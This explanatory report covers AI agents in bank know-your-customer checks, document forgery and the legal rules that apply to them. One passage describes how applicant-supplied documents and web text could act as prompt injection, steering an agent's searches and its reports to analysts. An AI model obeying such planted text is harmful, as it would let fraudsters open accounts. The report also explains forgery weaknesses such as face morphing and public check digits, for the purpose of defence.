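# Adversarial inputs to AI agents that verify identity and check compliance

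## What does an identity check establish, and which parts of it do AI agents now do?

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty of banks and other financial firms to establish who a customer is and what risk of financial crime they pose. Most of the work happens during onboarding, which runs from a person's or company's application to the opening of the account, but some continues for as long as the account exists. Banks commonly assign up to 10 to 15 percent of their full-time staff to KYC and anti-money-laundering work, according to *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, an article by McKinsey, a consultancy that helps banks automate that work.

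Firms have used software for parts of this work for years, but the use of AI agents is new. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as databases. It can read a passport scan, look up a company's owners, search the news and draft a recommendation. The applicant, meaning the person or company being checked, supplies much of what the agent reads. A dishonest applicant can therefore prepare an adversarial input, one designed to cause a wrong result in the system that processes it. How much harm such an input could do depends on which steps the agent has taken over and how much of the evidence comes from sources the applicant cannot influence.

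### One application from start to finish

When the owner of a small import company applies online for a business account, the bank first collects her name, date of birth, address and tax number, the company's registration details, and the names of its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). She also types a few lines on what the account is for, uploads a photograph of her passport and copies of the company's papers, and takes a selfie.

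Software, a person or both then check whether the document's layout matches the issuing country's design, whether the passport has expired, and whether the check digits in the machine-readable lines agree with the printed data. If her phone can read the passport's chip, the bank can also verify the issuing state's digital signature on the chip's data, which is much better evidence than a picture of a page.

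The bank then uses a program to compare the selfie with the passport portrait. The program produces a similarity score, and the bank accepts scores above a threshold. This comparison usually comes with a liveness check, which tests whether the face image comes from a live person at the camera.

In screening, the bank compares the names it has collected with sanctions lists, lists of people in prominent public office, and news reports of crime or misconduct (known as adverse media). Names are poor identifiers, so many hits concern somebody else, and a person or a program has to clear them. The bank then rates the risk by weighing the countries involved, the line of business, the ownership structure and the expected payments. A high rating leads to a deeper examination, for instance of where the money comes from.

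The bank then decides whether to open the account, refuse it or ask for more documents. If it opens the account, it monitors it by watching for payments that do not fit the customer's stated business, repeating the screening as the lists change, and updating the customer's file from time to time.

*The Know-Your-Customer Agentic AI Revolution* (Fantini, Rigoni and colleagues, 2025), a Boston Consulting Group paper, divides the field more coarsely into KYC proper (onboarding and ongoing due diligence), screening, and transaction monitoring. This division helps in interpreting banks' announcements, since "AI in screening" may refer to screening existing customers' payments, not new applicants.

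These steps check whether the document is genuine, whether it belongs to the applicant, and whether the customer poses a risk. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. A stolen passport is genuine, so only the face match can stop the thief from opening an account. Someone who opens an account in their own name and then hands it to a money-laundering gang has a genuine passport and a matching face, so only the risk rating and later monitoring can catch them. An honest applicant who poses no risk may still fail the document check because their passport is worn or water-damaged.

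Companies are harder to verify than people because there is no face to check. An authentic extract from a company register can describe a shell company without naming its real owner. The bank has to find out who owns or controls the company, then run the personal checks on those people.

### What the applicant controls

The applicant's hand is visible at every step, though not to the same degree.

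| Step | What the applicant supplies or can shape | What comes from independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Form fields, free text, company papers | Tax, address and credit records |
| Checking the document | Document image | Issuing state's signature on the chip; lists of lost and stolen documents |
| Matching the face | Selfie or video; the portrait in an uploaded image | Signed portrait on the chip |
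| Screening | Spelling of names; own web pages and press releases | Sanctions lists, court records, news archives |
| Rating the risk | Stated business and source of funds; company filings | Country and industry risk data |
| Deciding | Answers to follow-up questions | The bank's own policy and records |
| Monitoring | The payments themselves; explanations for them | Updated lists; information from other banks and the authorities |

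Company filings count as applicant-supplied material because a register often publishes what the company sent in, and how much checking an entry gets varies by country. Applicants can also influence what a web search finds. A news archive is hard for an applicant to alter, but a search for a company's name also returns the company's own site, and anyone can publish a flattering article.

Even when a source is independent, the bank usually searches it under the name and number that the applicant gave. If the name is false, a search of a sanctions list can return a correct result for the wrong person. The value of the later steps therefore depends heavily on the document check and the face match. Without a chip, nearly everything the bank examines in those two steps comes from the applicant.

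### Two ways to be wrong

A check can pass a fraudulent applicant, which is a false acceptance, or refuse an honest one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent applicants who pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of honest applicants whom the firm refuses.

There is a tradeoff between false acceptances and false rejections. If the bank raises the threshold for the face match, fewer impostors get through, but more honest customers with an old passport photo fail. Because most applicants are honest, even a low false rejection rate can mean that most of the people refused are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them fraudulent, and the check has a false acceptance rate of 5 percent and a false rejection rate of 2 percent. The bank accepts 5 frauds and refuses the other 95, along with 198 honest people. About two in three of the 293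 people it refuses are therefore honest.

Several checks stop more fraud than one only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss one fraud in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one fraud in a thousand passes all three. If the misses share a cause, as many as one in ten can pass. A bank that uses an AI agent may give one model several jobs that separate programs used to do, and whatever misleads the model in one job may mislead it in the next.

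Any published false acceptance rate is also limited because it describes only the frauds in its test set. Real applicants choose their inputs, and one who finds an input that passes the check can use it again.

### From a chain of tools to an agent

Older KYC automation uses a chain of narrow tools. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the text in an image into machine-readable text and fills in fields such as "date of expiry". Fixed rules then compare the fields with each other and with databases. Classifiers, models trained to make a single judgement, estimate whether a document image shows signs of editing or whether two faces match. Cases that fall outside the rules go to a human analyst.

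Much of an identity check runs very fast, and some of it doesn't require an AI agent. Goldman Sachs' *Account Onboarding*, technical documentation for firms that use the bank's platform, describes validations of tax numbers, KYC data and sanctions status that run in real time when a request arrives.

The argument for using agents is that fixed rules don't cover every case. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, said in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that if the work were only a matter of rules, the bank would not need thousands of people to do it. An applicant's driving licence may be about to expire, or two details may conflict. In a harder case Argenti described, a customer owns a company with a spouse, and the agent has to notice the joint ownership in the papers and conclude that the spouse needs a separate KYC check. Nobody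 wrote a rule for each such situation, and Argenti described the agents' work as "micro decisions within boundaries".

An agent works through a case in a loop. It is often a multimodal model, which takes both images and text as input, and it starts with the bank's policy and the applicant's file. It picks an action, such as a register search, reads the result, and picks the next action, until it can write up the case or pass it to a person. The payments company Stripe uses agents like this for KYC on businesses. *Platform or bust* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) describes how Stripe's engineers split the review into small tasks, because a whole case would not fit in an agent's working memory, and let several agents investigate different aspects of a business at the same time. The agents choose which tools to call and which data to fetch, and Stripe logs their decisions.

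*Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks* (Patil, Bid and Basu, 2026), an opinion piece by IBM researchers, predicts that "orchestrator" agents, which direct other agents, will replace today's sequential and separate checks. McKinsey distinguishes analytical AI, which scores and sorts (for example, to clear false hits in name screening), from generative AI, which extracts data and drafts text for an analyst, and agentic AI, which runs a case from start to finish. It recommends that one group of agents read accounts and company papers to identify the owners, that other agents check the output, and that humans handle the most complex exceptions, typically under 15 to 20 percent of the total. One person would supervise 20 or more agents, with quality checks on a sample of cases. McKinsey bases its estimate of the productivity gains, 200 to 2,000 percent, on its own experience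 with clients, and such a wide range suggests caution.

Most arrangements that banks and their advisers describe give AI agents a more limited role. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that the compliance platform remains the "system of record", while Anthropic's model Claude, on which Goldman is building, extracts, compares and flags for human analysts. BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* describes a similar division of labour for a retail credit application. Agents prepare a summary, the bank's existing models assess the credit risk, a human reviews the evaluations before the bank decides, and the controls after the account opens stay the same.

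Moving from a chain to an agent lets a dishonest applicant's document influence more of the check. OCR software feeding a date field passes on only a date, or something that fails to parse as one. An agent reads the whole page, along with free text and web results, and what it reads can affect which register it searches, whether it asks for another document, and what it tells the analyst. Agents are used because they can take all this into account, but this also gives misleading content more ways to affect the check. Such content includes text that arrives as data but that the model treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

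### What is live, and what banks have only announced

Goldman's project is the best documented. On 6 February 2026 the bank confirmed a CNBC report that it had spent six months working with embedded Anthropic engineers to build agents for trade accounting and for client due diligence and onboarding, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs teams up with Anthropic to automate banking tasks* (2026). Argenti described the work as "in the early stages" and expected a launch "soon", without giving a date, according to Sharecast News' *Goldman Sachs working with Anthropic to automate accounting, compliance roles*. His interview with American Banker makes the project's status slightly less clear, because he uses the present tense there, describing agents that "are reviewing documents". Five months later Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*,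 still mentioned only that Goldman had teamed up with Anthropic to automate client vetting. These accounts suggest that Goldman had built working agents by February, but it is unclear whether the agents now handle live applications.

JPMorgan was building a more ambitious onboarding system, in which agents would run the whole workflow. It was due in production by the end of April 2026, and the bank expected it to cut a process of up to five days to less than a minute, according to WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*. The bank set that target before launch, and it is also unclear whether the system went live on time. *Letter to Shareholders* (Rohrbaugh and Petno, 2026), published on 6 April by the heads of the bank's commercial and investment arm, does not resolve this. It reported that AI had allowed the bank to review more than twice the volume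 in transaction screening with half the manual checks. This result comes from actual operations, but it concerns payments rather than onboarding.

JPMorgan's private bank uses more conventional AI at onboarding. Its process combines licence scanning, automated data capture and AI quality checks on KYC files, according to Euromoney's *North America's best for digital solutions 2026*, and the bank projects that the quality checks will cut rejections by around a third. As of June 2026, the bank had yet to introduce agents that can work for hours without human intervention but planned to do so later that year, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026).

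The clearest case of KYC agents in daily use comes from outside banking, at Stripe. Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported in December 2025 that agents there do the research and human analysts still make the judgement calls. Staff rated the agents helpful 96 percent of the time, handling time per case fell by 26 percent, and analysts could review three times as many cases. The time saving alone would allow only about 35 percent more cases, so the threefold increase must be partly due to other changes or to a different way of counting.

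Little public information exists on how banks use AI agents for KYC. Mousavizadeh and Ayles run Evident, a research firm that tracks the AI tools that 50 large banks disclose, and at the end of 2025 they found few KYC tools in their database. They estimated that the top banks can automate about 40 percent of the KYC process, and added that most banks could not yet do KYC continuously. A month earlier, their newsletter had described an agentic KYC tool at Bank of Singapore. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) lists agentic KYC at BNP Paribas among the deployments of the second quarter of 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic began selling a set of financial agents that includes one for KYC screening, as Almazora noted, but this does not show how many banks rely on it.

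Broader adoption figures are hard to interpret. A KPMG survey that Almazora cites found 51 percent of banks piloting AI agents in mid-2026, for any purpose. Evident's counts are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 it reported that its 50 banks had released 25 agentic tools. In April 2026 Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *Gospel according to Jamie*, counted only 16 in production. In August Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *Agentic slowdown*, wrote that six banks had launched their first agentic tool during the second quarter and that more than half of the 50 now had at least one in production. If so, at least 20 banks had one before the quarter began, which is more than the number of tools in the April count. The meanings of "released", "launched" and "in production" probably vary somewhat between counts. Even a firm that does little but track these tools has trouble counting them consistently,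 so a single bank's press release needs careful reading.

The same August newsletter reported that the agentic share of banks' new AI tools had fallen from 30 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second. It attributed the fall more to ambition than to disappointment, because banks now want agents to take on whole processes, which takes longer. Governance also slows adoption. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* argued that banks lack a framework for how risk changes once a system makes decisions and acts on them, and that until they have one they will have to keep agents to limited, low-risk tasks. Onboarding a customer from start to finish is hard to describe as limited or low-risk.

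By October 2026 the doubts had reached the trade press. In *An agentic bank?*, a feature on Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised treating claims of AI adoption skeptically because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment. Evident's data support this advice. Only 27 percent of the new AI uses that banks announced in the second quarter came with a disclosed outcome, down from 41 percent in the previous quarter. In April, none of the 50 banks published a true return on its AI spending.

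The KYC figures that Stripe and JPMorgan report or project cover time saved, cases handled and rejections avoided. None of them is a false acceptance rate, so a faster check that lets in more fraudsters would look just as good on all of them. False acceptances can also take years to discover. Faraz Shafiq, who leads AI products at Wells Fargo, said at a conference covered by Mousavizadeh and Ayles that the bank may learn only five years after granting credit that the decision was wrong. A false acceptance at onboarding can stay hidden just as long, and some are never discovered.

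## How did document forgery change from paper to uploaded images?

A modern passport has protections that states added over about a century, as forgers found a way around each earlier one. Nearly all of them are designed for an official who is holding the passport. When banks began to accept photographs of documents, they could no longer check most of these protections.

### Photographs and security printing

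Britain put photographs in its passports in 1915, and in 1920 a League of Nations conference in Paris agreed on the first common passport standards. A photograph identifies the holder far better than a written description does, but a forger could replace the picture in a genuine passport.

Issuers responded by making the page hard to alter. A laminate, a clear film sealed over the photo and text, tends to tear or cloud when someone lifts it. Many newer passports have a rigid plastic data page with the portrait inside the plastic, so there is no photo to peel off.

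Security printing makes the page hard to copy by using very fine background lines, inks that change colour as the page tilts, holograms, and marks that show only under ultraviolet light. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the specifications for passports in Doc 9303. Its introductory part, ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, describes an anti-copying pattern of fine lines that blends into the background of the original but becomes visible in a scan or photocopy.

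Together these features are evidence that the issuer made the page and that nobody has altered it since. The evidence is stronger when the materials are hard to imitate and the inspector looks closely. An inexact copy of a hologram can still pass a quick glance. In July 2021 police in Barcelona found almost 2,000 counterfeit passports and identity cards for 56 nationalities, along with ultraviolet ink, card chips and hologram-like foils, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish police, Europol seize thousands of counterfeit digital ID cards, passports*. The main suspect had ordered materials for 1,000 French documents and 10,000 Spanish ones.

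### The machine-readable zone

The machine-readable zone is the lines of capital letters, digits and filler characters at the foot of a passport's data page. It repeats the holder's name, nationality, date of birth and document number in a form that software can read reliably. ICAO began work on it in 1968 to get passengers through passport control faster, and published the first specifications in 1980. Australia, Canada and the United States were the first to issue passports with the zone. In 2005 ICAO's member states agreed that every state would issue machine-readable passports by 2010 and that all older travel documents would expire by 2015.

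Several fields in the machine-readable zone end in a check digit. To calculate it, software treats each of the field's other characters as a number, multiplies it by a fixed weight, adds up the results and keeps the last digit of the sum. If a scanner mistakes a 3 for an 8, the result doesn't match the check digit, and the software detects the error.

Check digits also expose a forger who changes a birth date but forgets to update its check digit, so a mismatch is a reason to look again. But Doc 9303 publishes the formula, which involves no secret, so anyone can compute a correct digit for an invented person. A match is therefore almost no evidence that a state printed the line.

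QR codes on identity cards can create the same false confidence. In July 2026, police in Delhi arrested two men over a website that produced forged Indian identity papers. *2 booked for running inter-State racket involving fake Government ID documents* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that investigators had used the site to create a card for a fictitious person. The card's QR code scanned properly, but it held only what they had typed in and had no link to the official database. A QR code counts as evidence only if the issuer has signed its contents or the inspector compares them with the issuer's records.

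### The chip and its signature

ICAO's experts began studying biometrics, such as stored face images, in 1998. The work became more urgent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2006 ICAO added specifications for passport chips and digital signatures to Doc 9303. Britain and the United States began issuing ordinary passports with chips the same year.

The chip holds the data from the machine-readable zone, a digital copy of the portrait, and the issuing state's signature on both. The state makes the signature with a private key, a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot use that key to produce one. If a forger changes one letter of the name or one pixel of the portrait, verification fails.

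The reader must also check that the public key belongs to the state. Each country therefore runs a single national signing authority, which certifies the keys that sign its individual passports, according to *Making Secure Electronic Documents Cyber Resilient*, a guide from the Secure Identity Alliance, an industry association. The reader follows the certificates from the passport back to a national authority it already trusts.

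A valid signature proves that the issuing state approved the exact data it covers. Skill and good equipment don't help a forger produce one, though they did help with the earlier protections. The Barcelona workshop had card chips but no foreign state's signing key.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the data come from the original passport. Copied data include the signature, and the copy verifies just as well. ReadID's *Authenticity of ePassports*, an explanation by a company that sells chip-reading software, makes this point and notes that detecting clones takes a separate mechanism. The security part of Doc 9303, ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), specifies separate methods for authenticating the data and the chip. To authenticate the chip, the reader sends a fresh challenge, and the chip answers it using its own secret key. The key never leaves the chip, so someone who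 has copied only the readable data cannot answer.

Many checks never get this far, because the 2010 deadline covered the machine-readable lines but not the chip, and chips sometimes fail. ICAO stresses that a passport with an unreadable chip is still valid, but adds that the failure could result from a fraudulent attack. It advises a stricter inspection that still allows for an innocent explanation. A border officer can do this by examining the booklet, whereas a bank that falls back on an uploaded photo applies a weaker check when the chip evidence is missing.

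### Genuine documents in the wrong hands

Tynan (2021) reported that the Barcelona group also dealt in genuine documents stolen in Spain, which people who resembled the documents' owners used to enter the EU. According to HSToday, another group, based in Paris and Marseille, forged driving licences and identity cards, and in its early days also collected and passed on lost and stolen documents.

A list of stolen documents can help catch someone using another person's genuine document, if the owner has noticed the theft and reported it. Comparing the portrait with the person presenting the document can also help. Better printing and stronger signatures don't, because the document is genuine. If the owner lent or sold it, there is no theft report, so only the face comparison is left. A buyer may try to defeat that check by choosing a document whose portrait looks like them.

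A state can also issue a genuine document to someone who has lied about who they are. The Delhi police warned that the forged papers in their case could help people obtain real government documents. Those documents would have authentic security features and, if they have a chip, a valid signature on a false identity.

### Two people, one photo

Face morphing also gets around the face comparison. Software blends photographs of two people into one portrait that resembles both, and one of them submits it with a passport application. If the state accepts the portrait, it prints the image in the passport and stores a digitally signed copy on the chip. Either person can then use the passport, because the portrait will look enough like them to satisfy a border officer or a face recognition program.

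Face morphing works because most countries let applicants supply their own passport photo, according to *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020), a survey of the research. Researchers first described the technique in "The Magic Passport" (2014). Morphs are most convincing when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race, according to Ngan and Grother (2025) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An alert official would usually notice a blend of a man and a woman.

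Nobody knows how common morphed passports are. Ngan and Grother cite a 2018 German case, in which activists got a photomontage into a passport, and other cases from Slovenia. They write that traditional border and immigration work uncovered the known cases. These cases are a poor guide to the total, because such work misses good morphs.

The most direct response is to stop applicants from supplying the picture. Some authorities take the photo in person, and others rely on certified photographers or secure booths that send it straight to the passport agency. Applicants may have to travel far to have an attended photo taken. An unattended booth still has to detect somebody holding up a tablet that shows a morphed photo to the camera.

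Governments have also paid for software that detects morphs. The US Department of Homeland Security funded detectors and collections of test images, the US State Department and Australia's foreign ministry funded more test data, and the EU ran a research project called iMARS. NIST has published test results for detectors since 2019. Some detectors examine a single photo for traces of blending. They do well on morphs from software they were trained on, but often very poorly on morphs from other software. Others compare the suspect photo with a trusted one, such as a picture taken at a border gate, and their accuracy varies less between morphing methods.

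In May 2026 a detector could catch roughly 72 percent of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in a hundred, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. If one passport application photo in 10,000 were a morph, staff would investigate about 100 honest applicants for every 10,000 photos and still miss the morph more than a quarter of the time. Ngan has suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

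When someone renews a passport, the agency can also search its own database for faces that match the new photo. A genuine photo should closely match the applicant's earlier pictures, while a morph may match two different people, both less closely than usual.

If a passport office misses a morphed portrait and issues the passport, a bank will find a valid signature on the genuine chip and a good match with the selfie, whichever of the two people in the morph is applying. Ngan and Grother add that a fraudster can also put a morph on a fake document to defeat the face match in a remote check. The bank has a recent face image to compare with the suspect portrait, which a passport office often lacks, but this helps only if the selfie came from a live person at the camera.

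### What an uploaded photo leaves out

An officer holding a passport can tilt it, feel the page and put it under an ultraviolet lamp. A phone photo records one angle in whatever light the applicant has, and the phone or the upload software then compresses it. A hologram may come out as a bright smear, colour-changing ink shows only one colour, and the feel of the page is lost.

| Protection | What it proves to someone holding the document | What survives in an uploaded photo |
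|---|---|---|
| Portrait | Whose face the document goes with | The face, without the physical damage that would reveal a swapped picture |
| Laminate, inks and holograms | The issuer made the page and nobody has altered it | One view at best, with no movement, texture or ultraviolet marks |
| Check digits | The scanner read the lines correctly | Everything, but this was never proof of authenticity |
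| Signature on the chip | The issuing state approved these data | Nothing |
| The chip's own secret key | The chip is the original and not a copy | Nothing |

The check digits survive best in an uploaded image, but they are also the easiest protection to reproduce. Some firms ask the applicant to record a video while tilting the document in front of the camera, which restores part of the optical evidence if the video is real. Others have the applicant's phone read the chip, which holds data signed by the issuer. Digital identity wallets also use issuer-signed data, but without the booklet. Many financial institutions still accept a scan or photograph, according to the February 2026 statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*.

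Checking photos instead of physical documents removes most of a forger's work. The Barcelona workshop needed printers, laminators, cutting tools and a supply of foils. To pass a photo check, a forger needs only a picture, and the document it shows doesn't have to exist.

Physical forgery has continued because border and residence officials still ask for physical documents. On 27 May 2026 police seized about 800 forged European identity documents in a rented apartment in Alicante, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Europol dismantles migrant smuggling workshop forging EU IDs in Spain* (2026). The marketplace linked to the workshop offered both physical and digital forgeries, according to SC Media's *Fake document marketplace dismantled in Spain aiding migrant smuggling*.

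### Online marketplaces and generative AI

Yurii Nazarenko, the man who pleaded guilty in New York, started by making false document images by hand, and a good one could take him up to a week. After his release from prison, he told his story to Cox (2026) for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. He first sped up the work with templates, then built a website, OnlyFake, that filled in customers' details automatically. When generative AI became widely available a little later, he added it. The site could make an image look like a flat scan or a snapshot of a document lying on a desk or carpet.

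Prosecutors say that customers used the site to generate at least 10,000 images between 2021 and 2024. The site offered fake driving licences for all fifty US states and fake passports for about 56 other countries, and sold packages of up to 1,000 images. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. That is a lot for 10,000 images sold cheaply and in bulk, so the true number may be well above the prosecutors' minimum.

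It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI. By Nazarenko's own account, the templates and the automated website came first, and they had already replaced days of skilled work with a form that anyone could fill in. The prosecutors' statement doesn't mention AI. Generative models can produce faces of people who don't exist and a different background for every picture, which probably makes it harder to spot a batch of fakes by what they have in common. That helps fraudsters, but ordinary software had already made forgery cheaper.

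The VerifTools case supports this reading. The FBI began investigating in August 2022, after it discovered a conspiracy to use stolen identity information to get into cryptocurrency accounts. Agents generated and bought counterfeit New Mexico driving licences on VerifTools, an online marketplace, and traced about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds to it, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*, an August 2025 announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico. The announcement doesn't mention AI either. Users uploaded a passport photo, typed in false details, paid and downloaded the fake document. The first user registered in February 2021, well before AI image generators were in general use.

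Dutch police took the site's servers on 27 August 2025 and spent months analysing them. They found 636,847 registered users and 915,655 documents generated between May 2023 and August 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested*. That is about 1,100 documents a day, so the site produced more in two days than the Barcelona police found in their raid. In April 2026 the Dutch police arrested eight men suspected of using the service and ordered nine other suspects to report to them. Two of the nine were girls aged 15 and 16, which suggests that the service took little skill to use.

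Police have had some success against these services and can use the seized servers to trace individual customers. But Cox reports that OnlyFake inspired copycats, and the FBI has shut down only some of its competitors. The Dutch police have also begun talks with KYC providers about how to stop people from getting around their checks.

The police figures are unusually reliable because they come from the sellers' own servers, but they count documents generated and don't measure how many got past a bank. Some customers may have made several attempts at one document or never used the result, and the Dutch police say people also showed the images in street checks and to employers.

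The statistics that identity-check companies publish on the growth of forgery need more caution. Each company counts the fakes it caught among applicants to its own clients. If it signs up several cryptocurrency exchanges, its fraud rate may rise even though forgery in general has not. If it improves its detector, it will report more fakes from the same applicants. The count omits forgeries that passed, and the company has a commercial interest in the threat looking large.

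## What does the law require of the firm that runs the check?

Most countries' rules on checking customers follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, the legal name for most of what banks call KYC. Firms must identify their customers and verify who they are with reliable data from independent sources. Governments write the recommendations into national law, which is what binds a bank.

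An uploaded photo of a passport only partly meets this standard, because the state that issued the passport is independent of the applicant, but the applicant supplies the image.

FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a horizon scan from December 2025, describes how criminals in one country collected stolen identity documents, merged the victims' details with their own, and used the hybrid identities to open bank accounts and get past face recognition. FATF's advice is mostly general, such as stronger liveness checks, several layers of verification, and better-trained staff. In a more instructive case, a bank found a company's payments suspicious and asked for photographs of the company's premises. The bank's software detected that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. The company had supplied the photographs, but it could not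 influence the bank's own files, which the photographs were compared with.

The scan treats AI agents mainly as tools for criminals, who might use them to run laundering schemes with little human oversight. It says little about attacks on a bank's own agent, though it notes in a footnote that attackers have a strong incentive to target the predictive models banks use for risk scoring. FATF also notes that there is no enforceable global standard for regulating AI, but under its Recommendation 15, firms must assess the risks of new technologies. A bank that uses an agent in onboarding therefore has to consider how applicants might mislead the agent, even where no law mentions agents.

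### Verifying a customer in the US, the EU and Britain

The US customer identification rule largely lets the bank choose how to verify a customer's identity. Under *Title 31* of the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the bank must obtain a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for them. Its written procedures must enable it to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The bank can check documents, such as an unexpired driving licence or passport, compare the applicant's details with a credit bureau or public database, or do both. Its procedures must also cover customers who never appear in person and documents the bank doesn't recognise.

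A US bank may finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after the account opens, so the account can be active before anyone knows whether the passport is real. The bank must decide in advance what the customer may do with the account in the meantime, and when it will close the account if verification fails.

US law also requires the bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, independent testing, a named person in charge, staff training, and continuing due diligence, which includes a risk profile for each customer and monitoring for suspicious transactions. Independent testing matters most when an agent runs the checks. A tester could estimate the agent's false acceptance rate by submitting known forgeries and counting how many pass, though the rule doesn't require that particular test.

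In the EU, national laws based on a 2015 directive still govern customer checks. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding, which have applied since October 2023, add technical detail. Under the guidelines, a bank should assess a remote onboarding system before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards. When no employee takes part in the session, the bank should make sure the applicant takes the photo or video during the session, run a liveness check, and use a reliable algorithm to compare the face with the document. The guidelines come much closer than the US rule to describing what a remote check has to do.

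On 10 July 2027, a single EU regulation will replace most of the national rules. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a firm will be able to verify a customer with an identity document, adding information from reliable and independent sources where relevant, or with electronic identification that meets the "substantial" or "high" assurance level in EU law. The firm must normally verify the customer before the business relationship starts. A bank may open an account earlier only if safeguards prevent the customer from making transactions until the checks on the customer and its owners are complete.

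The wording on documents is weak because it allows the independent information to be "accessed directly or provided by the customer". A register extract could qualify whether the bank downloads it or the applicant uploads it, although the applicant can edit only the uploaded copy. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, sets out draft requirements for standard, simplified and enhanced due diligence in its *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). The final technical standards will settle some of the uncertainty about documents by specifying which sources count as reliable and independent.

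The European Banking Federation (EBF) has asked that its members be allowed to keep their existing remote identification methods until the EU's digital identity tools are fully available. The request is reasonable on practical grounds, since a bank can't require a digital identity wallet that its customers don't have, but granting it would also prolong the use of uploaded photos.

Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, as amended, require firms to verify a customer's identity using a reliable source independent of the customer. Documents issued by an official body count as independent even when the customer supplies them, so a genuine passport qualifies but a forged one does not. The regulations set a more demanding test for electronic identification. The process must be secure from fraud and misuse, and it must give enough assurance that the person claiming an identity is the person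 who holds it. Of the three systems' rules, this test comes closest to addressing adversarial inputs, because it concerns whether the process can withstand deception.

### Companies and their owners

The systems differ more on companies. US banks must identify the beneficial owners of most business customers, but they can generally rely on what the customer tells them unless they know of facts that call it into question. They are also unlikely to be able to check the answer against a federal register. In August 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, permanently exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Only some foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report, and only on owners who aren't US persons.

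The EU regulation takes the opposite approach. A bank must consult the central ownership register, but the register alone doesn't satisfy the duty to verify. If the register disagrees with what the bank has collected, the bank must normally report the discrepancy within 14 days. This is a useful constraint on an agent that reads company papers, because its conclusion must be checked against a separate record, however persuasive an uploaded ownership chart may be. The company probably supplied the register entry too, but it did so earlier and to an authority, so a lie has to be consistent across both.

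FinCEN proposed changes to the US due diligence rule on 17 November 2026. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) lists three main changes to the collection of owners' details, including a change to how often banks must collect them. In a statement (FDIC, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US banking supervisor, welcomed the greater flexibility for banks. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

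### What applies now and what comes later

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| US customer identification rule | In force | None set |
| US programme rule for banks | In force; agencies have proposed a reform | 12 months after a final rule, if they adopt the proposal unchanged |
| US due diligence rule on company owners | In force; FinCEN has proposed a revision | Comments close 19 January 2027 |
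| US programme and reporting duties for investment advisers | Adopted but postponed | 1 January 2028 |
| EU national laws and remote onboarding guidelines | In force | The regulation takes over on 10 July 2027 |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Adopted but not yet applicable to banks | 10 July 2027 |
| UK Money Laundering Regulations | In force | None set |

AMLA planned to send its revised due diligence standards to the European Commission in the third quarter of 2026, according to an article on Mondaq. The standards will apply at the same time as the regulation. Banks won't have to redo every existing customer's file by July 2027, but they should start with high-risk customers.

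The US programme reform could change when a bank faces enforcement over an agent's errors. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed to focus enforcement on "significant or systematic failures" instead of technical breaches. The comment period ended on 9 June, and the final rule would take effect a year after it is issued, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July.

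This would seem to favour a bank whose agent lets an occasional forger through, but an agent's mistakes are less likely to be occasional, because every branch and product that uses the same model shares its weaknesses. A flaw could be systematic from the first day, and supervisors might treat it as systematic even while the known losses are small.

### Who answers for a vendor's or an agent's mistake

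The firm is legally responsible for the check, even if an AI agent carries it out. An agent has no legal personality, so nobody can fine it. Buying the check from a vendor doesn't transfer the duty either, though the vendor may owe the firm compensation under their contract.

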